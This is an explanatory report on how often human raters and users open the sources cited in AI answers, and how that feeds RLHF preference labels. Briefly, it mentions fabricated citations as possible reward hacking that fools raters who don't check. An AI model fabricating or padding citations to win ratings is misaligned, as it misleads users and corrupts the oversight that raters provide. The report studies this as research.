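# How often human raters open and check the sources an AI answer cites

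## What does it mean for a rater to check a cited source?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often attach citations to their claims. A citation is a link or reference that lets a reader look up where a claim came from. Users read these answers for their own purposes, while raters score or compare them. Some raters are volunteers or participants in an experiment, and others are annotators, whom a company or research group pays to produce labels for training or evaluating a model. Raters' judgments help shape the answers that later models give, so it matters whether raters check the cited sources. Most published measurements describe users and experimental participants, and few directly measure annotators.

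### From a comparison to a training signal

Developers use raters' judgments to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they have the first model produce many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

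The rater's work comes in the middle step. An annotator sees a question with two answers, A and B, and marks which is better, often on a scale of five or eight points that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Whatever the scale, developers usually reduce the mark to one binary fact: this answer beat that one. This record is a preference label. The reward model assigns each answer a score $r$, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater would prefer A:

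$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that the rater chose A. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice, so here it is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to make these penalties small. It uses only the question, the two answers and the choice, so it treats a label the same way whether or not the rater opened a source.

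The label also doesn't mean that the chosen answer is correct. As Lambert points out, it is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the labels. Many use AI models to produce labels because it is cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference at a dollar or more and that of an AI-generated one at under a cent. The companies behind the leading models do not publish how they balance human and AI labels.

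AI developers added citations to answers partly to help raters. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained an OpenAI model to browse the web and collect passages as references. Without references, raters would have had to research each claim independently, which the team considered difficult and subjective. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made a similar argument for having their DeepMind model quote its sources word for word, because raters can judge a quote faster than a link to a whole page. In both projects the relevant passage appeared with the answer, so raters did not have to find it.

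Commercial products usually present sources as links or numbered citations, a design that *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes as common. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told six models to cite any sources they consulted, and between 85% and 98% of each model's responses contained at least one link. When an answer gives only a link, the rater has to do the work that the quotes had removed. A link also proves little by itself, since Naboulsi (2026) observes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to anyone who does not check.

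### The steps of a check

Suppose an AI answer states that the Harrow Bridge (an invented bridge) opened in 1931, and attaches a link. A careful rater would go through these steps:

1. Notice the link.
2. Hover over it, if the interface offers a preview, and see the page's title, its site and perhaps a line of text.
3. Open the page.
4. Find the passage about the opening.
5. Compare the passage with the claim. Is it the same bridge and the same year, and is 1931 the year of opening or the year when construction began?
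6. Judge whether the page is a reliable source on the matter.

In the strict sense, a rater checks a cited source by opening it, finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the claim. Noticing the citation or hovering over it comes before checking. Judging reliability is a further step that many studies do not ask raters to take.

Finding the relevant passage can be a slow part of checking a source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that annotators comparing AI-written summaries with their source documents sentence by sentence spent more time locating the evidence than on anything else, so their annotation tool highlighted likely passages. The guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) advised annotators to search the source text with Ctrl+F and to try paraphrases of the key terms, because the AI system may have reworded what it drew on. Both groups of annotators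 already had the source text. A rater who starts from a link may instead find a paywall or a dead page. Liu, Zhang and Liang gave their annotators an "Article Not Accessible" option for such cases in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*.

Most studies log only whether a rater hovered over a link or opened it, because software can record both without asking the rater anything. Neither shows that the rater read the page. A cursor can cross a link by accident, touchscreens usually have no hover, and a rater can open a page and close it two seconds later. The number of opens is therefore an upper limit on how many checks raters made by opening the cited page. It leaves out raters who judged a quoted passage shown beside the answer or looked the claim up elsewhere. Liu and colleagues collected stronger evidence by requiring annotators who judged that a page fully or partly supported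 a claim to paste in the sentences that justified the verdict, if they could isolate any. An annotator can hardly do that without finding the passage.

Some interfaces make it hard to distinguish previewing a source from opening it. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents a design that lets readers explore a citation in small, easy steps, first by expanding an excerpt in place and then by viewing evidence from the works the excerpt cites. Participants in a lab study used all parts of the design. In an interface like this, a log of opened pages would leave out much of the reading.

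### Support, truth and usefulness

Developers often ask a rater to judge three things at once: whether the cited source supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the answer is useful. An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an AI answer says the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and cites a tourism site that gives that year, but the town's records correctly show 1934. The claim is supported but false. If the answer had said 1934 and cited the same site, the claim would have been true but unsupported. If the user had asked whether lorries may cross the bridge, neither answer would have been much use.

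Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed the test for support that Liu and colleagues later adopted. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". The source need not contain the statement word for word. In one of their examples, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. It supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, because the reader can do the subtraction. Rashkin's team deliberately avoided judging whether statements are true, as did Liu and colleagues, who wrote that "verifiability is not factuality". Rashkin's team also left the quality of the source to a separate measure.

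The word "supported" does not mean the same thing in every study, because projects give raters different rules. Nakano and colleagues' annotators could count a claim as supported if it was common knowledge. Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic". Menick and colleagues told raters that an answer was not supported if the raters knew it was false, so their view of whether the answer was true could affect their rating of support. The guidelines in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) instead required annotators to use only the displayed passage and ignore outside knowledge about whether the claim might be true.

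Even with that instruction, Menick and colleagues found that raters often judged answers to be supported when they were not true. They tested their model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, though it is literally false. Across the benchmark, raters judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. In a separate evaluation, raters saw the same answers without the quotes, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. A benchmark built from trick questions probably exaggerates the gap, but it is fairly clear that the model gave supported answers more often than true ones. A model that must quote a source can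 find a page with the slogan much more easily than a page stating that energy drinks do not give people wings.

Judging whether an answer is true is a different task from checking its cited sources. For one evaluation, Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors to compare the model's answers, stripped of their references, with popular answers from Reddit. They told the contractors to judge which answer was more accurate, to use a search engine for any claim that was not obvious, and not to click any links in the answers. The open rate should therefore have been zero, even though the contractors had been asked to check facts.

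Answers that raters find more useful can have citations that support their claims less often. Liu and colleagues had 34 Mechanical Turk crowdworkers rate how useful each answer was before seeing its citations, then judge whether the citations supported the claims. Of the four AI search engines in the study, Bing Chat had the highest share of citations that supported their claims (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating (4.34 out of 5). YouChat had the lowest share (63.6%) and the highest rating (4.62). The correlation between the two measures was −0.96, but it was calculated from the averages of only four products from early 2023, so it is weak evidence about current systems. Liu and colleagues' explanation was that products that copied closely from their sources had well-supported sentences that did not always address the question.

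Some researchers therefore record the judgments separately. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), five experts marked each answer against seven yes-or-no criteria, including accuracy and whether it answered the question. In a separate part of the form, they flagged each unfit source, marking web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant and editor-vetted articles as outdated. Nakano and colleagues had annotators rate the trustworthiness of the references and mark how well each claim was supported before giving an overall verdict. But for most of the project those intermediate steps were optional 90% of the time, and only the overall verdict was used in training.

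### What an open rate counts

An open rate is the share of cases in which somebody opened a source, and it means little unless the reader knows whether a case is a citation, an answer or a rater. Suppose ten raters each judge ten different answers, and each answer has five citations. Two raters open one source on every answer, two others open only one source each, and the remaining six open none. The raters have opened 22 sources, so the open rate is 4.4% of citations, 22% of answers or 40% of raters.

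| Denominator | Cases with an open | Open rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Answers | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| Citations | 22 of 500 | 4.4% |

All three rates are correct. The rate per rater shows how many people ever open a source, whether they do it once or ten times. The rate per answer comes closest to what matters for training, since each judgment of an answer can feed into a label. The rate per citation shows how much of the cited material anyone looked at. If all ten raters had judged the same ten answers, we could also calculate the share of distinct answers for which at least one rater opened a source. That share would be 100%, because the two diligent raters would have opened a source for every answer, even though eight of the ten judgments on a typical answer would still have come from people who opened nothing.

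The measured rate of source checking can depend on whether it is counted by person or by task. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants, who were not annotators, each had source links in four of their tasks. Of these participants, 119 (39%) clicked on a source at least once, while clicks occurred in 318 of the 1,232 cases where links were available (26%). The 45 people who clicked in all four tasks account for 180 of those 318 cases.

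The rate per citation also depends on how many links a product displays. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results, cited 8.5 sources on average, excluding the 327 of 3,481 overviews that cited nothing. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of mental health questions, the median English-language answer from ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews had 10 to 12 citations, but a few very long lists raised ChatGPT's mean to 32. If the invented answers had ten citations each instead of five, the rate per citation would fall from 4.4% to 2.2% with no change in anyone's behavior.

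Browsing records add one more denominator, the page visit, which the software logs each time someone loads a page with an AI answer on it. If the ten raters had loaded every answer twice, their 22 opens would be 11% of 200 visits.

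## How often do people open sources when asked to judge an AI answer?

In experiments that logged clicks, people who had to judge AI answers opened a cited source for between about a tenth and a little over half of the answers. Researchers recruited most of these people through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, websites where people do short tasks for pay. None of them were annotators, but they worked in somewhat similar conditions, judging one answer after another for a small payment. Their behavior is therefore some indirect evidence about annotators, but the rates vary too much to use any one of them as an estimate of the rate among annotators.

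### A quarter of the answers, and a few of the people

The most detailed record comes from a 308-person experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where participants opened a source for 25.8% of the answers that came with links. The researchers ran it in August 2024 with US adults from Prolific. They paid each participant $3.75 for a median session of 15.3 minutes, or about $14.70 an hour.

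Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, for example whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had tested the questions on 50 people and kept only those that fewer than half got right, so most participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", supposedly a prototype AI system. The researchers had actually prepared the answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and half of them were wrong. Four of the eight answers had three links underneath. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. Participants then gave their own answer and rated how well Theta had justified its answer.

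The rate of 25.8% hides a sharp split between people. If every participant had had the same chance $p = 318/1232$ of opening a source each time, the expected number who did so for exactly $k$ of their four answers would be

$$308 \binom{4}{k} p^k (1-p)^{4-k}$$

| Answers with an open, out of 4 | Participants | Expected if everyone had the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | 93 |
| 1 | 33 | 130 |
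| 2 | 18 | 68 |
| 3 | 23 | 16 |
| 4 | 45 | 1 |

Most participants opened a source either every time or never. Only 45 of them (15%) always did, while 189 never did. Each session had only four answers, so some of the 189 might have opened a source in a longer one. Even so, the open rate in an experiment like this depends heavily on how many habitual openers are in the sample.

The answers themselves had much less effect on how often participants opened a source. When Theta explained its verdict, participants opened one for 25.0% of its right answers and 22.1% of its wrong ones. Without an explanation, the figures were 28.2% and 27.9%. The difference between answers with and without explanations was small enough to be chance, and participants opened sources no more often when Theta was wrong than when it was right.

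### Did opening a source help?

Participants who opened a source were right more often, but when Theta was wrong, most of them still ended up with the wrong answer. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct.

| | Opened a source | Had links, opened none | Had no links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 81.7% | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| Theta was wrong | 37.0% | 24.2% | 19.5% |

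Participants opened a source for 154 of Theta's wrong answers, and in about 97 of those cases they agreed with Theta anyway.

The gap between 37.0% and 24.2% may not be the benefit of opening a source, because participants chose whether to open one. Careful people probably open more sources, and they may also get more questions right for other reasons, such as reading the explanation closely. Someone who already doubted Theta would be more likely both to click a link and to reject the answer. Either tendency would produce a gap even if nobody learned anything from the pages.

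Comparing answers with and without links is fairer because the researchers randomly chose which questions came with links. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 27.4% of the time with links and 19.5% without. Offering links therefore helped by about eight percentage points, even though participants ignored them three quarters of the time. It is unclear how much of this gain came from reading the pages, since links also affected people who opened none. For example, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources.

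Many people opened a source and still got the answer wrong, probably because many of them never found the relevant passage. Bad sources are probably not the main reason, since the researchers found that the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, though they could not fact-check every statement.

Clicking any one of the three links counted as opening a source, but the relevant fact could have been on another page or far down a long one. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on answers for which they opened a source and 1.08 minutes on the others, which leaves roughly one extra minute to open the page, find the passage and compare it with the claim.

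Participants could have spotted some of Theta's errors without opening a source. Its wrong answer about Brazil put more than two thirds of South Americans there, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve wrong answers with explanations contained a contradiction like this. Participants were right in 30.3% of cases when the explanation was contradictory and 16.7% when it was consistent. That gap is about as large as the one between people who did and did not open a source, although it is based on only three questions.

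Links also raised the ratings, even when participants didn't open them. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised the average rating of its justification from 2.58 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale if its answer was right, and from 2.81 to 3.90 if it was wrong. Participants opened a source for only about 28% of these answers, so most ratings came from people who hadn't opened one. Participants who opened a source gave lower ratings than those who had links but opened none, particularly when Theta was wrong (4.08 against 4.87). Reading the source may have lowered their opinion of the answer, or they may have opened it because their opinion was already low.

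### Opening sources while a researcher watches

In June 2024, two months before the experiment, the same team ran a smaller study in which people opened sources 63.8% of the time, far more often than in the experiment. Sixteen people were each paid $20 to spend about an hour on a video call, answering questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The researchers point out that thinking aloud in front of someone can change how people behave. A participant who has to explain why they believe an answer may feel they should look at the source.

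But the two studies differed in other ways that could account for much of the gap. ChatGPT gave sources in 47 cases, and participants checked them in 30 (63.8%). ChatGPT often gave sources only because a participant had asked for them, and people who ask for sources are likely to open them. Between the first and second rounds of questions, the researchers showed participants example prompts, one of which requested sources. The number of cases with sources then rose from 17 to 30. The researchers recruited the 16 participants through social media, mailing lists and Slack groups rather than from Prolific, and half had technical knowledge of language models. No group did the same tasks unobserved, so being watched could account for anything from a few percentage points to most of the gap.

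Checking seems to have worked better here than in the experiment. When participants checked sources, they ended up agreeing with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in only 4 of 30 cases. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with every square. ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the mistake after looking at the sources. Unlike Theta's judges, these participants could also keep questioning ChatGPT.

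### Medical questions

Two experiments with medical questions found higher open rates than the Theta experiment. Both used eight yes-or-no questions and an AI that was wrong on half of them, and both let participants search the web.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports the earlier of these experiments, from September 2023. Its 404 participants came from Mechanical Turk and earned $5 for about 20 minutes. Of these, 290 saw answers from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's AI search assistant, some of them reworded to sound less certain. They clicked at least one link for 30.6% to 34.9% of answers, depending on the wording. Yet they reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources for 64.2% to 71.6% of answers, about twice as often. Self-reports are a poor substitute for click records because people may misremember or exaggerate, and some participants apparently counted reading the list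 of links as reading the sources. One wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

The same paper also gives much lower click rates, between 2.7% and 7.2%, which come from a statistical model of the same clicks. The model gives each person and each question its own tendency:

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + u_i + v_q)}}$$

Here $b$ is a common baseline, $u_i$ is how inclined person $i$ is to click, and $v_q$ is how much question $q$ invites clicking. The low figures describe a typical person on a typical question, where $u_i$ and $v_q$ are both zero. If most people never click and a minority nearly always do, the typical person's chance of clicking is close to zero even if a third of all answers get a click. The raw percentages are the better guide to how many answers people checked. The gap between the two sets of figures suggests that a minority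 of people opened most of the sources here too.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports the highest open rate among studies of unobserved participants. Its 192 participants were recruited through Prolific and paid $12 an hour. Nearly all had degrees, and none worked in medicine. They could open the cited links or use a Google search panel on the page. Participants who saw plain answers opened a link for an estimated 55.7% of the answers and searched the web for 34.2%. A second group, who saw each answer broken into reasoning steps with an uncertainty score for each step, opened a link for only 31.8%. The researchers suggest that this group relied on the scores instead of checking.

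These estimates are rough. For the group that saw the step-by-step scores, the researchers estimate that participants clicked a link for 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones. Both rates are below 31.8%, so they cannot average to it. The 55.7% estimate is more believable, because participants in the group it covers reported using the links for about half of the answers.

The researchers suggest that these people may have opened so many sources because medical questions are serious, the search tools were prominent and many participants already distrusted AI answers. Another possible reason is that the researchers excluded 83 of the 275 people they recruited (30%) for failing screening or attention checks. People who fail attention checks probably don't open many sources, so excluding them would raise the open rate. A company that kept its less attentive annotators would see a lower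 rate. Exclusions vary widely between studies. *I'm Not Sure, But…* excluded 38% of responses, while the Theta experiment excluded under 4%.

### Hovering and opening

The 9.77% figure in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measures hovering over citations, not opening sources. On 13 March 2024, 303 people recruited through Prolific each typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They earned $2 for a median of 17 minutes. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the website showed them with zero, one or five citations, as numbers in brackets. Hovering over a number displayed the source's web address.

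The researchers write that participants "manually checked" 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%), and that 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42.1%) checked at least one. They counted a mouse hover as a check. Someone using a mouse has to hover over a link before clicking it, so the share of answers with an opened source was probably lower than 9.77%, though how much lower is unknown.

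The 83 people who hovered over citations in this experiment did so on an average of 2.3 of their ten answers, whereas the people who opened any of Theta's sources did so for an average of 2.7 of their four. The researchers expected participants to hover less as they worked through the ten questions, but found no such decline. Among participants who saw five citations, 58% hovered at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Five citations may have made people more curious, or a row of five numbers may just be easier to cross with the cursor by accident.

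The website in this experiment searched Google for pages related to each ChatGPT answer and cited the top results, rather than sources ChatGPT had used. For some participants, it instead cited pages found for other people's questions, so the citations were effectively random. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. The remaining gain of about 0.13 points could easily be chance, because each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09. The evidence that relevant citations increase trust is much stronger than the evidence for the researchers' conclusion that even random ones do.

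Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had hovered over. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this account, people check because they are already doubtful. Hovering over a random citation did not noticeably lower participants' trust in the answers that followed, possibly because they could not tell from a bare web address that the citation was irrelevant.

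Hovering also depends on the layout of the page. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, paid 394 people from Prolific $3 each to write short essays with an AI assistant. When the sources were always visible, participants hovered over them about 24 to 27 times each. When participants had to expand a list or hover over a citation to see the details, they did so only about four or five times. In every layout, they rarely clicked on sources, averaging between 0.32 and 0.85 clicks per person over the whole session. Participants sent the assistant almost five messages on average, so they opened sources for at most about 7% to 18% of the answers.

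In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems, study the answers and evaluate their accuracy. They gave no instructions about the references, and recorded hovers and clicks separately. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Hovers outnumbered clicks on every system.

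The paper's main text does not state what the 12% is a percentage of. If the students clicked 12% of references, they opened about one page per answer, since ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in the researchers' separate analysis of the nine systems. If they clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they opened nothing for about seven out of eight answers.

Twelve people are also too few to measure behavior that varies so much from person to person. If one student had opened a reference for every answer and the other eleven had opened none, the rate would have been 8%. If habitual openers were as common among students as in the Theta experiment, a group of twelve would have a 15% chance of containing none. The study is reasonable evidence that asking people to evaluate accuracy does not by itself get most of them to open sources, but it cannot show which of the nine systems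 leads people to check more.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | People | Task | Pay | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I’m Not Sure, But…* | 290 Mechanical Turk workers who saw AI answers | Medical questions, web search allowed | $5, about $15 an hour | September 2023 | Opened a source for 30.6–34.9% of answers |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 Prolific participants who saw citations | Rate trust in answers to own questions | $2, about $7 an hour | March 2024 | Hovered on 9.77% of answers; 42.1% of people hovered at least once |
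| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, observed study | 16 people on video calls | Answer questions with ChatGPT | $20 for about an hour | June 2024 | Checked sources in 63.8% of cases that had them |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, experiment | 308 Prolific participants | Hard factual questions, no web search | $3.75, about $15 an hour | August 2024 | Opened a source for 25.8% of answers with links; 38.6% of people opened at least one |
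| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Evaluate the accuracy of nine systems | Not stated | About July 2025 | At most about 22% hovers and 12% clicks, denominator unclear |
| He and Liu | 394 Prolific participants, including a group without sources | Write a short essay | $3, about $10 an hour | Published December 2025 | 0.32–0.85 clicks per person |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 192 Prolific participants, nearly all graduates | Medical questions, web search allowed | $12 an hour | Published 2026 | Opened a link for an estimated 31.8–55.7% of answers |

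The rates differ partly because of how the researchers collected their data. Ding's team counted hovers, and the 63.8% comes from people a researcher was watching. Excluding those two results and the 12 students, the rates range from below 20% of answers for essay writers to about 56% for graduates with medical questions.

The task probably explains much of the remaining variation. People answering a yes-or-no question have a reason to open a source, because it might settle the answer. The essay writers had less reason to check any particular claim. In a later experiment, *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), participants had to cite at least four sources but could do so by dragging a source into the essay without opening it. People who don't have to judge an answer seem to check least. According to browsing records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026),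 users very rarely click the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews.

The stakes may also matter, since the highest rates came from medical questions. But the stakes were hypothetical, because nobody was going to take a drug based on the answer and none of the papers mentions a bonus for getting it right. The medical experiments also differed from the Theta experiment in their participants, exclusions and interfaces, so the subject matter may not be what raised the rate. The clearest evidence that the interface matters comes from comparisons within single experiments, where people from the same pool did the same task. Adding uncertainty scores to each reasoning step cut the open rate by over 20 percentage points in Villavicencio's experiment, and He and Liu's essay writers clicked least when hovering showed them a preview of the source.

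In all three experiments with yes-or-no questions, the AI was wrong half the time. The Theta researchers acknowledge that real systems were already far more accurate. Participants in that experiment got no feedback on their answers, but some would have noticed errors anyway and become more suspicious. Annotators who judge a more accurate model have fewer errors to notice, so they may open sources less often than these participants did.

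## How often do ordinary users follow the citations in AI answers?

Ordinary users open cited sources far less often than most people in those experiments did. In the best-known study, US adults clicked a cited source on about 1% of their visits to pages with a Google AI Overview.

### Google's AI Overviews

The 1% figure comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study. Pew recorded the web addresses that 900 adults visited in March 2025. They loaded Google results pages 91,121 times, for 68,879 distinct searches, and about 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

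The browsing records contained page addresses but not page contents, so in April the researchers reran every search and collected the results, including up to three sources cited in each overview. They then looked at what each person did after visiting a results page.

| What the user did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | |
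| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

On the remaining visits, about two thirds of the total, people searched again or went to a site the results page did not link to.

The 1% could be somewhat too low or too high. Google may have changed an overview between the original search and April, which would have caused the researchers to miss some clicks, and they also missed clicks on any source after the third. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a shorter account of the same study, explains that a click counted towards the overview if the link appeared both there and in the ordinary results, which could make the figure too high. The figure also probably rests on only one or two hundred clicks, since 12,593 of the searches produced an overview.

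The lower rate of clicks on ordinary results might have little to do with the overviews themselves, because Google shows them more often for long searches and questions, and someone who asks a question may need only a sentence in reply. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that controlled for the number of words in the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's baseline tendency to click. In its estimates, an overview still cut the odds of a click on an ordinary result by about 47% for a two-word search that was not a question, and by about 21% for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, though the second estimate is imprecise. The researchers ran a similar regression for ending the session but none for clicks on cited sources, so the 1% is not adjusted for these factors.

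People also differed greatly in how readily they clicked, and someone one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking a result. The experiments showed a similar split between people who habitually opened sources and everyone else.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 US adults through Prolific and tracked their desktop browsing with a Chrome extension in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension silently removed every AI Overview. Another 396 saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews were hidden. The two groups barely differed on searches that didn't trigger one. Random assignment rules out other explanations that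 a regression can't, so this is strong evidence that overviews cause people to visit fewer websites.

In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that sources cited in overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That is about three clicks on a cited source per hundred overviews if they mean clicks on pages with an overview, and closer to ten if they mean clicks on all results pages. Both rates are higher than Pew's 1%, possibly because the extension recorded clicks directly, or because people who do online studies on a desktop computer click more than the public does. But 72% of the searches with an overview led to no outside click, so users in this group opened a cited source for at most 28% of overviews, and probably far fewer.

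### Chatbots and a newspaper's search page

Users of ChatGPT rarely visit outside websites from it either. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analyzed the desktop browsing of US households in a panel run by the web traffic measurement company Comscore. Between October 2024 and July 2025, households visited an outside website from ChatGPT in 5.4% of 409,133 sessions. A session is one conversation, but returning to it after more than an hour starts a new session. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never visited an outside site from it.

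The rate is even lower when measured per message, because a session can contain many messages. In July 2025, the only month with good message records, a visit followed 1.3% of the messages sent by logged-in users.

Neither figure measures how often users open citations. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search and have no sources to open, so the rate among answers with citations is probably higher. But some visits were to tools and shops rather than cited sources, and the records do not show which link a user clicked. Visits also seem to depend on the type of task. About 13% of sessions included a visit when the household's other browsing at the time was mostly academic or technical, more than twice the overall rate.

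The same households visited an outside site after 31.1% of their Google searches, about twice the 15% that Pew found for ordinary results on pages without an overview. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Shi and colleagues counted any outside visit that came from Google before the household's next search, while Pew's researchers counted only the next page, and only if it matched a link they had collected. The companies could measure clicks on citations directly, but when OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, the figure measured searches, not clicks.

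Users open more sources when they are looking for the sources themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analyzed an experiment that *The Washington Post* ran on its own website in October and November 2024, with 37,561 readers. Some of the readers who searched the site saw an AI answer citing up to five *Post* articles above the usual results, while the others saw only the results. In the group with AI answers, about 14% of searches were followed by a click on a cited article. These readers were already looking for articles on a newspaper's website, and every citation led to another page of the same site, so they had much more reason to keep reading than someone who asks Google a quick question.

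### What people say they do

People report opening sources much more often than the browsing records suggest. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. Just over half had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the previous week. Of those, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

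These answers are hard to reconcile with Pew's browsing data, although the Reuters Institute describes the two as broadly in line. If the 8% of respondents who chose "always" had clicked a source for just one overview in eight, and nobody else had clicked any, the overall rate would already have been 1%, assuming everyone saw the same number of overviews.

One reason for the gap is memory, since people may remember opening a source and finding something surprising, but few remember the many overviews they only read. Social desirability probably contributes too, because checking sources sounds responsible and people tend to describe themselves favorably. The institute warns about both problems.

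The question was also open to interpretation. "Often" might mean half the time to one person, once a week to another, and "often, when it matters" to a third. Respondents may also have counted clicks on ordinary results, which in Pew's study were eight times as common as clicks on cited sources on pages with overviews. Many people are unsure what they are looking at, and 19% of those surveyed did not know whether they had seen an AI-generated answer that week.

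Survey answers would not match a log even if they were perfectly accurate, because a survey counts people and a log counts visits. Suppose one person sees four overviews in a month and opens a source for two of them, while two other people see 98 each and open nothing. A survey would find that one person in three often clicks through, but a log would show two clicks in 200 visits, or 1%. If people who search a lot are less likely to click on any given page, this difference could explain much of the gap. Nobody has published survey answers and logs from the same ordinary users, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to misreporting. The earlier medical experiment had both for its participants and found a twofold gap.

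The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that, in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often clicked from chatbots to original sources. That is a share of all respondents, including people who never use a chatbot. Only about 10% used one for news each week. If all the frequent clickers were in that group, they would make up about 40% of it, close to the one third who said they did so with AI answers in search.

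### Wikipedia references, before AI answers

Readers rarely opened sources before AI answers existed either. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged how readers of the English Wikipedia, excluding its editors, used references over four weeks in March and April 2019. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views, with a rate of 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones. They hovered over a footnote for at least a second on 1.4% of page views. Of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia's articles cited, 93% received no clicks during the month. Wikipedia has so many readers that the total still came to more than 14 million clicks, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people use the site.

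Readers rarely open Wikipedia's references either, so a low open rate is not unique to AI. Wikipedia's rate is not directly comparable with the 1% for AI Overviews, though, because a reader may look at one paragraph of a long article and never reach most of its references.

The Wikipedia data also suggest that readers open references mainly to find information the article lacks. Piccardi and colleagues matched short articles with long ones of similar topic and popularity. Readers clicked references on 0.68% of views of the short articles and 0.27% of views of the long ones. When an article grew longer between October 2018 and April 2019, the share of readers who clicked its references fell. Longer articles contain more claims to check, so readers who were mostly checking the text would probably have clicked references more often in them.

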